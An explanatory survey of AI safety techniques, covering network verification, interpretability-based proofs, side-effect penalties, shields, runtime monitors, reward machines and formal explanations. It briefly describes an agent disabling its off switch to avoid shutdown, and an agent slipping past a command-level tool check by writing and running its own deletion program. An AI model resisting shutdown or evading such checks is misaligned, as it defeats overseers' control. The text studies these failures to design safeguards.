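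Verification researchers can reply that their tools handle more than robustness. In the competition, tools also checked whether a drone's controller is stable, whether a database index's errors stay within limits, and whether an estimate of a component's remaining life moves in the right direction as its sensor readings change. This is a good answer for controllers and predictors, because each of their inputs and outputs has a known meaning, such as a speed or a voltage, and an engineer can write down what should happen. It is a weaker answer for chatbots, whose inputs have no such fixed meaning.

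Until recently, the language for stating properties limited even the engineers. The designers of the power grid questions needed sines and cosines, which the competition's format did not support, so they built that part of the specification into the network. A new version of the format, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. Support for several networks matters for global robustness, which requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs in the input range. Katz and colleagues defined this property in 2017 by comparing two copies of a network, but could prove it only for small networks. Researchers are still working on the problem, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows.

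Proofs about a network also need to be part of larger proofs about the machine that uses it. The obvious approach is to describe both in a proof assistant, but Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down the network may crash the proof assistant, since even networks considered small can have tens of millions of parameters.

Another reply is to choose more meaningful neighbourhoods, as the designers of two sentence classifiers in the competition tried to do for text. One classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants by changing the spelling, words or phrasing. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier then had to show that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

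α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 of these questions, and the property was false in 662 cases. Some of those failures may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The successes have the opposite weakness, since a rephrasing that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Still, the designers suggest a sensible use for such classifiers, as filters that screen messages before they reach a larger system. A developer would then need proofs only about the filter, though those proofs would not cover what the larger system does with the messages that get through.

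Researchers have also applied verification methods directly to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, keeps the same prediction for the next word when the numbers that represent its input shift slightly. The tested version has 124 million parameters and chooses among 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words. For shifts of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. But it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen because smaller factors had let some wrong results through. The larger factor produced no wrong results in 450 tests, which is encouraging but not a proof. Replacing one word with another also usually shifts the numbers by much more than 0.002, so the result has little to do with how people misuse language models.

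The criticism is therefore right about conversation but weaker elsewhere. In a car's vision system or an aircraft's controller, small changes in the input are common and can be dangerous. General-purpose models that accept images have a similar weakness, since an attacker can change their output by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. For other uses of these models, the obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the specification, as Seshia and colleagues described in 2016.

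### Proofs based on how a network works

A verifier like α,β-CROWN treats a network as a large set of arithmetic operations and does not use any explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning research, looks for such explanations by working out what the individual parts of a network compute. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues combined verification with mechanistic interpretability in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They aimed to prove a lower bound on a model's average accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than a guarantee for the neighbourhood of a single input.

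"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024) studies small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. Running such a model on every possible list would prove its exact accuracy. If a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are 64^4 lists, or about 17 million. Each additional number multiplies that total by 64, so the method is infeasible for a language model.

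An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. If the model pays more attention to larger numbers and then outputs the number it paid most attention to, it may be enough to check how it treats pairs of numbers and derive from this that it succeeds on most complete lists. But a proof that skips details has to assume the worst case for them, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the model actually has.

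Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. This suggests that proofs can be used to test explanations as well as to certify models. Interpretability researchers often find it hard to tell whether an explanation is right, and the length and strength of the resulting proof give them a numerical test.

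The main obstacle was "structureless errors." An explanation of a model never accounts for every weight, and what remains looks like random noise. Most of this noise cancels out in practice, but a proof must allow for all of it pushing in the wrong direction. In a model with many layers, these allowances accumulate until the guarantee is worthless.

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in California, had already proposed giving up the demand for certainty. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), they studied heuristic arguments, which produce a best estimate instead of a guaranteed bound. The basic rule is to assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Under this rule, one expects noise in different parts of a network to cancel out unless there is a reason it should not.

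In the network with two units, each unit is active half the time when x is chosen at random between −1 and 1. Assuming the units are independent gives an estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. But one unit's input is always the negative of the other's, and taking this into account lowers the estimate to zero, which is correct. A new fact can also overturn a conclusion in non-monotonic logics, but there it leads to a statement being withdrawn, whereas in a heuristic argument it changes a number.

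The method could matter for safety because some failures are too rare for testing to find. If a model does something catastrophic once in a trillion inputs, a developer will probably never see it in a test, but an estimate based on the model's structure might show that the probability is not zero. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on which connections people have noticed. Someone can also bias the estimate by mentioning only the connections that favour one answer, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true.

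Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating such small probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small transformers and outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to measure. One family of methods searched for inputs that produce the rare output. The other, closer to heuristic arguments, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extended it to the rare cases. Both were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and searching for inputs was the most accurate.

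## Side effects and safety rules in reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2026

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, it usually starts without a written description of what each action does, and it has no incentive to take account of anything that does not affect its reward.

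In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this indifference one of five research problems. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but listing everything in the room that the robot could damage may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues therefore asked for a general penalty on changing the environment. Such a penalty might carry over from a painting robot to a cleaning robot, since both should avoid knocking over furniture.

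"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described flaws in the obvious ways to penalise side effects. An agent penalised for every difference from the initial state will try to stop other people from changing things too. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The penalty could instead apply to the agent's control over its surroundings, using a standard measure from information theory, but that measure counts a button that cuts the power to a million houses as only one bit.

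A footnote links the problem to knowledge representation through the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to cover what the action changes and, somehow, everything it leaves unchanged. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper is cited only near the end, among earlier calls for work on safety, and not in the discussion of side effects.

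### Penalising lost options

At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measured a side effect by the options it destroys. One of them was Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on self-trust in a proof assistant. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

task reward − β × d,

where d measures the damage and β sets how much the damage counts. To calculate d, they compare the current state x with a baseline state b, which stands for the world without the agent's interference:

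d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0).

R(x, s) is the reachability of s from x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can eventually get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. In another version, it also shrinks with the number of steps required.

Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with two vases, each either intact or broken. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and at first the robot can reach all of them. Once it has broken one vase, it can no longer reach 10 of them, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. Once it has broken both, it can no longer reach 15, so d = 15/20 = 0.75. An older measure depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

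Because the penalty for side effects is a number, a valuable task can outweigh it, so the agent may break eggs to make an omelette and still walk around a vase. Under Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, an agent could not make a forbidden change, however valuable the task.

Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything (inaction), and the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). They tested these in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent walks to its goal. In another, the agent earns reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the third, which comes from the 2017 collection *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the agent's way, and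 the shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | mostly good | good | pushed into the corner |
| Relative reachability, starting state | takes the dish off the belt | good | good |
| Relative reachability, inaction | good | puts the vase back on the belt | good |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | good | good | good |
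| Return to baseline only, stepwise inaction | good | good | pushed into the corner |

The table gives the results for the version that counts steps. An agent without any penalty did well in the sushi and vase worlds, so those two worlds test whether the penalty itself causes trouble. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stops a customer from eating the sushi, because that would change the world irreversibly. With the inaction baseline, the agent rescues the vase, collects its reward and then puts the vase back and lets it break, because it would have broken without the agent.

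These results are averages over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each. For every world and penalty, Krakovna and colleagues picked the β that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. In practice, a designer who had that measure could use it as the reward. The exact method also compares every state with every other, which is practical only in very small worlds. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

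### Protecting random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, considered goals instead of states. The designer supplies extra reward functions, numbered 1 to n, which can be random. For each of them the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward of type i that it could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

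penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Here R is the original reward, scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ expresses how much the designer distrusts R. The method is called attainable utility preservation. Suppose two extra goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner reduces the first to 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is 6 and the scale is 16. With λ = 0.67, the value in the main experiments, the push lowers the agent's reward by 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25.

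The penalty also applies when the agent increases its abilities. Turner and colleagues included this with shutdown in mind. An agent that faces shutdown can keep all its goals within reach by disabling the off switch, and a penalty on lost abilities alone would not discourage that.

They compared several agents in five gridworlds, with 30 random reward functions for the extra goals:

| Agent | Crate stays out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Does not undo its own rescue | Does not interfere with others |
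|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, with a perfect model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, original version | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary learner | no | no | no | yes | yes |

As few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects, even though the agent had been told nothing about crates or people. Turner and colleagues suggest that accidents tend to interfere with many goals at once, so protecting a few arbitrary goals protects others too. They attribute their method's better score to the design of the comparison, and expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same design. Krakovna and colleagues later adopted their stepwise baseline and credited them for it.

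The right λ is still hard to find. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ while the system runs and gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This helps with tuning, but the guarantee means little unless someone can recognise a bad outcome. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which extended attainable utility beyond gridworlds, warns developers not to rely blindly even on a well-tested penalty.

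### Was the 1994 work reinvented?

Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, but both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which does. Krakovna and colleagues also trace the problem back to McCarthy and Hayes. Their examples include an omelette and an agent that deletes files unnecessarily. Weld and Etzioni had used both examples, but people could easily think of them independently.

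Reinforcement learning researchers mostly reinvented the problem of side effects, although Amodei and colleagues knew the 1994 paper and cited it for something else. The solutions have less in common. The restore constraint compares the final state with the first one, as the starting-state baseline does, so it has the same weakness in a world that changes by itself. Weld and Etzioni had named the static world as one of the first assumptions to give up, but later researchers lost little by not reading this in the original, because Amodei and colleagues gave the same warning in 2016. The other two baselines, and the attempt to manage without a list of things that matter, go beyond the 1994 paper. Neither penalty uses that paper's dont-disturb constraints or its planner's ways of repairing a harmful plan.

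### Planners return to the subject

Planning researchers returned to side effects through machine learning. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) begin with the broken vase example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and call incomplete objectives an overlooked topic in classical planning. The body of their article does not mention Weld and Etzioni. Klassen and colleagues suggest that one reason for the neglect is that people write planning models by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to express a side effect. Models learned from data may contain many more facts, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* asks planning researchers to prepare for such models.

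In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory across land that it shares with a beaver and a raccoon. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and the animals cannot enter oily squares. The truck can clean up to three of them. Klassen and colleagues distinguish three types of side effect:

- a changed fact, such as oil on a square, that the goal did not ask for
- a blocked goal, which another agent could have reached before the truck's journey but cannot reach afterwards
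- a spoiled plan, where another agent can no longer reach its goal in the way it intended, though it may have another way.

They rewrite the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can minimise any one of these. To minimise changed facts, they require the planner to check off every fact that is not part of the goal once the truck has arrived, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore changes the fewest facts. To minimise blocked goals, they have the planner save a copy of the final state, try to reach an animal's goal from there, and restore the copy before trying the next goal. Each goal it fails to reach adds a penalty. They prove that the solutions with the lowest penalty correspond to the plans with the fewest side effects of the chosen type.

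Their experiments covered twelve problems, two of which only added irrelevant objects to another. The totals for the other ten are:

| What the planner minimised | Changed facts | Spoiled plans, out of 52 | Blocked goals, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects considered | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Spoiled plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

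Changing the world as little as possible is a poor substitute for considering other agents. On one problem tested by Klassen and colleagues, the plan that changed the fewest facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. Plans that interfered less with other agents took between 5 and 97 seconds to find, compared with about half a second for an ordinary plan. The researchers deliberately chose problems in which agents can get in each other's way, and their approach requires somebody to list the goals and plans to protect.

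Their symbolic version made it easy to specify whose options matter. A tall robot that preserves only its own abilities may put a tool on a high shelf that shorter agents cannot reach. A planning model lists each agent's actions separately, so the planner can work out what each agent loses. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea back to reinforcement learning by adding others' expected future rewards to the agent's own. The designer chooses how much weight to give others, so agents can range from self-centred to selfless.

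A second addition draws on the distinction between what is true and what somebody believes, an old subject in knowledge representation. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a paper for a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith counted unwanted changes to people's knowledge as side effects. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may break nothing, but its owner no longer knows where the cups are. The researchers could prevent such effects only in some cases.

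### Computing a shield

A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. Some rules should hold whatever the reward, and a planner can treat them as conditions that no plan may violate. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) speed up this kind of planning by learning which states inevitably lead to a violation. A learning agent needs the same information before it acts, and a shield can supply it.

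Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted a method that Roderick Bloem and others had proposed two years earlier for systems that do not learn. They describe reinforcement learning and formal methods as having "mostly isolated" views of safety. Their method has four steps:

1. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic.
2. The engineer also supplies a rough model of how the environment may respond to each action.
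3. A program treats the two as a game between the agent and the environment, and works out from which states the agent can always avoid breaking the rule.
4. The resulting shield lets through only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those safe states.

Consider a water tank whose level is a whole number and must not exceed 10. The rule is

G(level ≤ 10),

where G means "at every step". According to the model, opening the valve for one step adds 1 or 2 to the level, and closing it never raises the level. The agent chooses whether to open the valve, and the environment chooses how much water flows in. At level 8, opening leads to 9 or 10, which the rule allows. At level 9, it may lead to 11. The shield therefore forbids opening at 9 or above, and the agent can always close the valve instead.

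In this tank, looking one step ahead is enough. But suppose that the valve, once open, has to stay open for three steps. The program then works backwards:

- At level 9 with one more open step to come, the level may rise to 11. The tank has not yet broken the rule, but the agent can no longer be sure of keeping it, so the program removes this state from the safe ones.
- At level 7 with two open steps to come, the next state may be level 9 with one to come. The program has just removed that state, so it removes this one too.
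- At level 5, opening the valve may lead to level 7 with two open steps to come. The shield therefore forbids opening at 5 or above.

At level 4, three steps with the valve open add at most 6, so opening it is still safe. The tank used by Alshiekh and colleagues holds 100 litres, also has a three-second rule, and must never run dry. Its game has 602 states, and its shield blocks opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

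A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the agent's choice when it is unsafe. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces the rule in any environment that fits the model, and that it forbids an action only if some such environment could then produce a violation. Learning only narrows the choices that the shield allows. Gordon had shown in 2000 that narrowing a safe plan keeps it safe, but Alshiekh and colleagues do not cite that work.

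Their experiments used two gridworlds, a simulated car, the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* and the tank. Where they report the time, computing a shield took two seconds or less. The car learned to drive around a block faster with a shield and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and left the score about the same. Both agents for the tank found the best way to run it, and the shielded one found it sooner.

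Amodei and colleagues had praised the verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system, but thought formal verification was often infeasible for modern machine learning. A shield avoids much of that difficulty because it treats the network as a black box, so a larger network does not make the shield harder to compute. But a shield requires information about the state of the world. The *Seaquest* agent received only the screen image. Its shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, whereas a shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors.

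### Checking whether reality fits the proof

The game method needs a model with a limited number of states, but cars and aircraft move continuously. André Platzer, who had received one of the 2015 safety grants, describes their motion with differential equations and proves properties of the equations with a theorem prover. In 2018 Nathan Fulton and Platzer combined such proofs with reinforcement learning. An engineer first specifies which actions a controller may take in each situation and proves that all of them are safe. The agent then learns which of these actions is best.

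Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one second, it covers 11 metres, reaches 12 metres per second and then needs another 14.4 metres to stop. A controller proved safe would therefore permit that acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 25.4 metres away.

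All this assumes a dry road, so a monitor compares the car's actual motion with the equations. If the car is still moving at 7 metres per second after braking for one second, instead of the predicted 5, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer's agent then stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to conditions that the model covers. This may be too late, because a car 12 metres from the obstacle could stop in time on the dry road but needs almost 17 metres on this wet one.

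Their next paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), uses several models at once and drops those that observations contradict. The agent may take only actions that are safe according to all the remaining models. A car with models for both dry and wet roads would keep the distance needed on wet roads until it had evidence that the road was dry. The guarantee requires one of the models to be right, which is easier than getting a single model right in advance. In *Intersymbolic AI* (2024), Platzer treats the monitoring method as a form of shielding and gives these systems as examples of combining symbolic and learned AI.

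### Writing the task as a machine

Logic can also describe what an agent should achieve. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) observe that learning algorithms usually treat the reward as a black box, even though a person wrote the program that calculates it. They write the reward as a small finite-state machine and show it to the agent.

Suppose a robot should fetch coffee and take it to an office. The reward machine starts in the state "no coffee yet" and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee maker. When the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and stops. A reward based only on the robot's position could not express this task, because arriving at the office should be rewarded only if the robot has already visited the coffee maker.

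Giving the agent access to the reward machine also lets it learn more from each experience. If the robot enters the office without coffee, it can work out that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if it had been carrying some. In experiments across several tasks, agents that used the machine's structure learned from fewer attempts and ended up with better behaviour. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, including many properties that people usually write in temporal logic. But they only set rewards, so an agent that loses reward for breaking something may still break it while learning, or whenever the reward for the task outweighs the deduction.

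### Who supplies the model and the rule?

The main drawback of shields, as Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to provide at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. They think this is unavoidable because what is safe depends on the state of the environment. Their best reply is that the model can leave out almost everything. For the water tank, it has to include how fast water can flow in and out, but it can omit the heater's energy use, which the agent learns for itself.

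A newer reply is to learn the model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say that designers seldom know the dynamics that matter for safety. They estimate a range for each transition probability from samples, then compute a shield that keeps the agent safe with at least a chosen probability, even if the true values are the worst in those ranges. The agent can still choose any safe behavior. However, the guarantee becomes statistical, and someone has to collect the samples. If the dangerous events are crashes, the samples probably have to come from a simulator, which is itself a model.

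These replies do not solve the problem of writing the safety rule. The rule for a tank is obvious, but "do no harm" has no agreed formal version. Side-effect penalties were meant to avoid the need for a list of rules, but they give up the guarantee that shields provide, and the version of attainable utility preservation that passed every test had a perfect model of its world. Shields are therefore most useful for machines whose dangers an engineer can name and measure. Proving a general AI system safe is a much more ambitious goal, and it is an open question whether anyone could model enough of the world to do it.

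### Agents that run on language models

By 2026 rule enforcement for language-model agents mainly took a simpler form. These agents act by calling tools, for instance to run a command, edit a file or send a message, and developers commonly place a check between the model and its tools. The check may block certain commands, restrict the agent to certain folders, or ask the user before a risky step. It sits in the same place as a shield that inspects the agent's choices, and it works however large the model is. Researchers have also proposed formal languages for rules about the order of tool calls, for example that an agent may not send anything outside the company after reading a confidential file.

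Most such checks compare one proposed action, or the actions so far, with a rule. They do not model how the environment will respond, and no program has solved a game to find the safe states, so they can miss an action that is harmless in itself but makes later harm unavoidable.

An agent asked to free disk space has the same job as the softbot of 1994, and a check can easily stop it from using the delete command on files that have no backup. But the agent can also write a new program and run it, and a check that examines only the command to start the program will not detect which files the program deletes. Restricting the agent to a few folders limits the damage but does not solve this problem. Weld and Etzioni's planner did not have the problem because a person had written down the effects of every command in advance, which no one has done for a program the agent has just written.

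## Explanation, belief change and norms: knowledge representation after deep learning, 2017 to 2026

Weld and Etzioni's planner depended on descriptions written by hand, as was normal in knowledge representation. Deep learning then overshadowed this approach. In July 2022 researchers in the field met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to assess its state. Delgrande and colleagues reported in the manifesto they wrote after the workshop that knowledge representation had fewer academic jobs and fewer students, and a reputation for being theoretical and perhaps esoteric.

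The manifesto describes how each field could address a weakness of the other. Explicit rules could help neural networks reason systematically, which they often fail to do, and learning could fill knowledge bases, which take a lot of work to write by hand. But learned knowledge is noisy, while most symbolic methods are designed for carefully formulated statements with precise meanings. The two communities also use different terms and disagree about how much theory and experiment a paper needs. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the workshop, early enough for the manifesto to discuss whether such a system counts as knowledge-based.

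Most of the recommendations are about sustaining the field. Delgrande and colleagues want the KR conference to welcome applications, benchmarks and competitions, and to meet alongside machine learning conferences. They also want a new textbook, since the main one was nearly 20 years old. None of the recommendations concerns safety, which has no section of its own and comes up in passing, in remarks on safer robots, on verifying that networks withstand attacks, and on social norms for machines that share space with people.

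The manifesto treats explanation as a bigger opportunity, but raises a problem with explaining a network through a readable set of rules that imitates it. If the rules imitate it badly, the explanation is unreliable, and if they imitate it well, the rules could replace the network. Some researchers in automated reasoning avoid this dilemma by explaining one decision at a time, using the exact model.

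### Reasons that guarantee a decision

Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has an income (x1) and either owns a home (x2) or has a guarantor (x3). The classifier is

x1 and (x2 or x3).

It approves an applicant who has all three. Why? A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that guarantees the answer. If S is the set, v the applicant's actual values and f the classifier, the requirement is that

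for every input x, if x agrees with v on everything in S, then f(x) = f(v).

All three inputs together always meet this requirement, so the interesting reasons are the minimal ones, from which no input can be removed. The minimal reasons here are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. An income and a home are enough to get the loan with or without a guarantor, as are an income and a guarantor with or without a home.

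A program can find one of them by starting with all the inputs and trying to drop each in turn:

1. Without x1, the set {x2, x3} does not guarantee approval, because the applicant might have no income. Keep x1.
2. Without x2, the set {x1, x3} still guarantees approval. Drop x2.
3. Without x3, only {x1} is left, which is not enough. Keep x3.

The result is {x1, x3}. Trying the inputs in another order can give {x1, x2}.

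One can also ask which changes would reverse the decision. Losing the income would reverse it, and so would losing both the home and the guarantor, so the minimal sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Such a minimal set always shares a member with every sufficient reason, so a program that has all the sets of one type can calculate all those of the other. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which knowledge representation researchers used to find faulty components in machines. Changing a set of inputs that reverses the decision also produces an adversarial example, if one counts the number of inputs changed instead of the size of each change.

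Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche published early work on such explanations in 2018, and Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva followed in 2019. Darwiche's group translated classifiers into logical forms that make these questions easy to answer. Marques-Silva's group relied more on constraint solvers, much as network verifiers do.

### A score of zero for the input that decides

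Most people who explain a model's decisions use scores instead. The best-known tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the winnings when that member joins the team, taken over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings of a set of inputs are the model's average output when those inputs keep their actual values and the others vary.

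If all eight types of applicant are equally common, the loan program's scores are about 0.46 for the income and 0.08 each for the home and the guarantor. That seems reasonable, since the income is in both sufficient reasons. But the scores do not always agree with the logic. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small model for which they do not:

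| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and the only minimal sufficient reason is {x1}. As long as x1 is 1, x2 makes no difference. The critics call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason, so x2 is irrelevant here. Calculating the scores requires four averages of the model's output: 0.75 with neither input fixed, 1 with only x1 fixed, 1.25 with only x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed.

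- If x1 joins first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1. If it joins second, the average falls from 1.25 to 1. The changes of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel, so x1 scores 0.
- If x2 joins first, the average rises from 0.75 to 1.25. If it joins second, nothing changes. So x2 scores 0.25.

The input that settles the answer gets no credit, and the irrelevant one gets all of it.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how often this happens by calculating exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one at least once. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because it counts a function even if only one of its 16 combinations of input values is affected. The problem occurred in about 10% of individual decisions.

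Most of those functions are unlike anything that anyone would train. The tests on published decision trees in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) are more telling. For a tree that diagnoses a disease from symptoms such as neck stiffness and seizures, an irrelevant input ranked above a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases. For a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, this happened in 82 of 486 cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang published a revised version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024.

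### What defenders of the scores can reply

Létoffé and colleagues quote two users who acknowledge the criticism but argue that SHAP works, pointing to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. This is true of the citations, but discoveries that later hold up would be some evidence that the scores are useful for finding hypotheses.

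A better reply is that the scores and the logic measure different things. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out the usual mathematical case for Shapley values, including the property that an input scores zero if it never changes any prediction. The small model above does not violate this property, because x2 is irrelevant when x1 is 1 but strongly affects the output when x1 is 0, and SHAP averages over both cases. The score describes how far an input moves the output from its average, which does not necessarily identify the inputs that guarantee the output.

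Huang and Marques-Silva had already answered this objection. Because a decisive input can score zero, they write, they cannot think of any meaning for the scores that would not mislead a decision-maker. They also quote earlier advocates of the scores, who had written that an input with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The dispute depends on whether "the prediction" means this applicant's result or the model's behaviour in general. A rejected applicant, or a doctor checking one diagnosis, probably means the individual result, so the critics are right about the most natural use. A developer who wants a rough picture of the model may reasonably want the average.

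Researchers outside this group have also raised doubts. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) say it is debatable whether Shapley's axioms are relevant to explaining models. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) studied the common practice of averaging the size of an input's scores over many cases and dropping the input if the average is small. They constructed a model that clearly depends on an input even though the input's score is zero in every case that can occur. SHAP mixes values from different cases, so it also runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, and the model's behaviour on those combinations can hide the dependence. Other researchers had already exploited this weakness in 2020 to make an unfair algorithm look fair, which matters if auditors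 rely on such scores.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the average also covers the unusual combinations. They prove that a small average then justifies dropping the input. The critics from automated reasoning chose a different repair in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), which keeps Shapley's method but changes the quantity divided among the inputs. A set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise. In the loan example, the scores become 2/3 for the income and 1/6 each for the home and the guarantor. In the small model, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. Political scientists use the same type of calculation to measure the power of voters in a committee.

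### How large a model can formal explanation handle?

A program can quickly find a minimal sufficient reason for decision trees and several other simple models, but for a neural network every step of the search is a verification problem. To check whether some pixels guarantee the label, a solver has to consider every possible value of all the others. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so trying to drop them one at a time takes 784 checks, and these cover far larger changes to the image than most robustness questions do.

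Létoffé and colleagues avoid this problem by checking only a sample of cases, such as the training data. A set of inputs counts as a reason if no case in the sample contradicts it. Their tool, nuSHAP, took an average of 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP. But the guarantee now covers only the sample, so the method loses part of what distinguished it from its rivals.

They also compared the two tools' rankings of the most important inputs, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.84 for a small dataset of flower measurements and 0.0 for the digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong a claim for the flower data. The comparison cannot show which ranking is better, because it uses the new scores as the standard.

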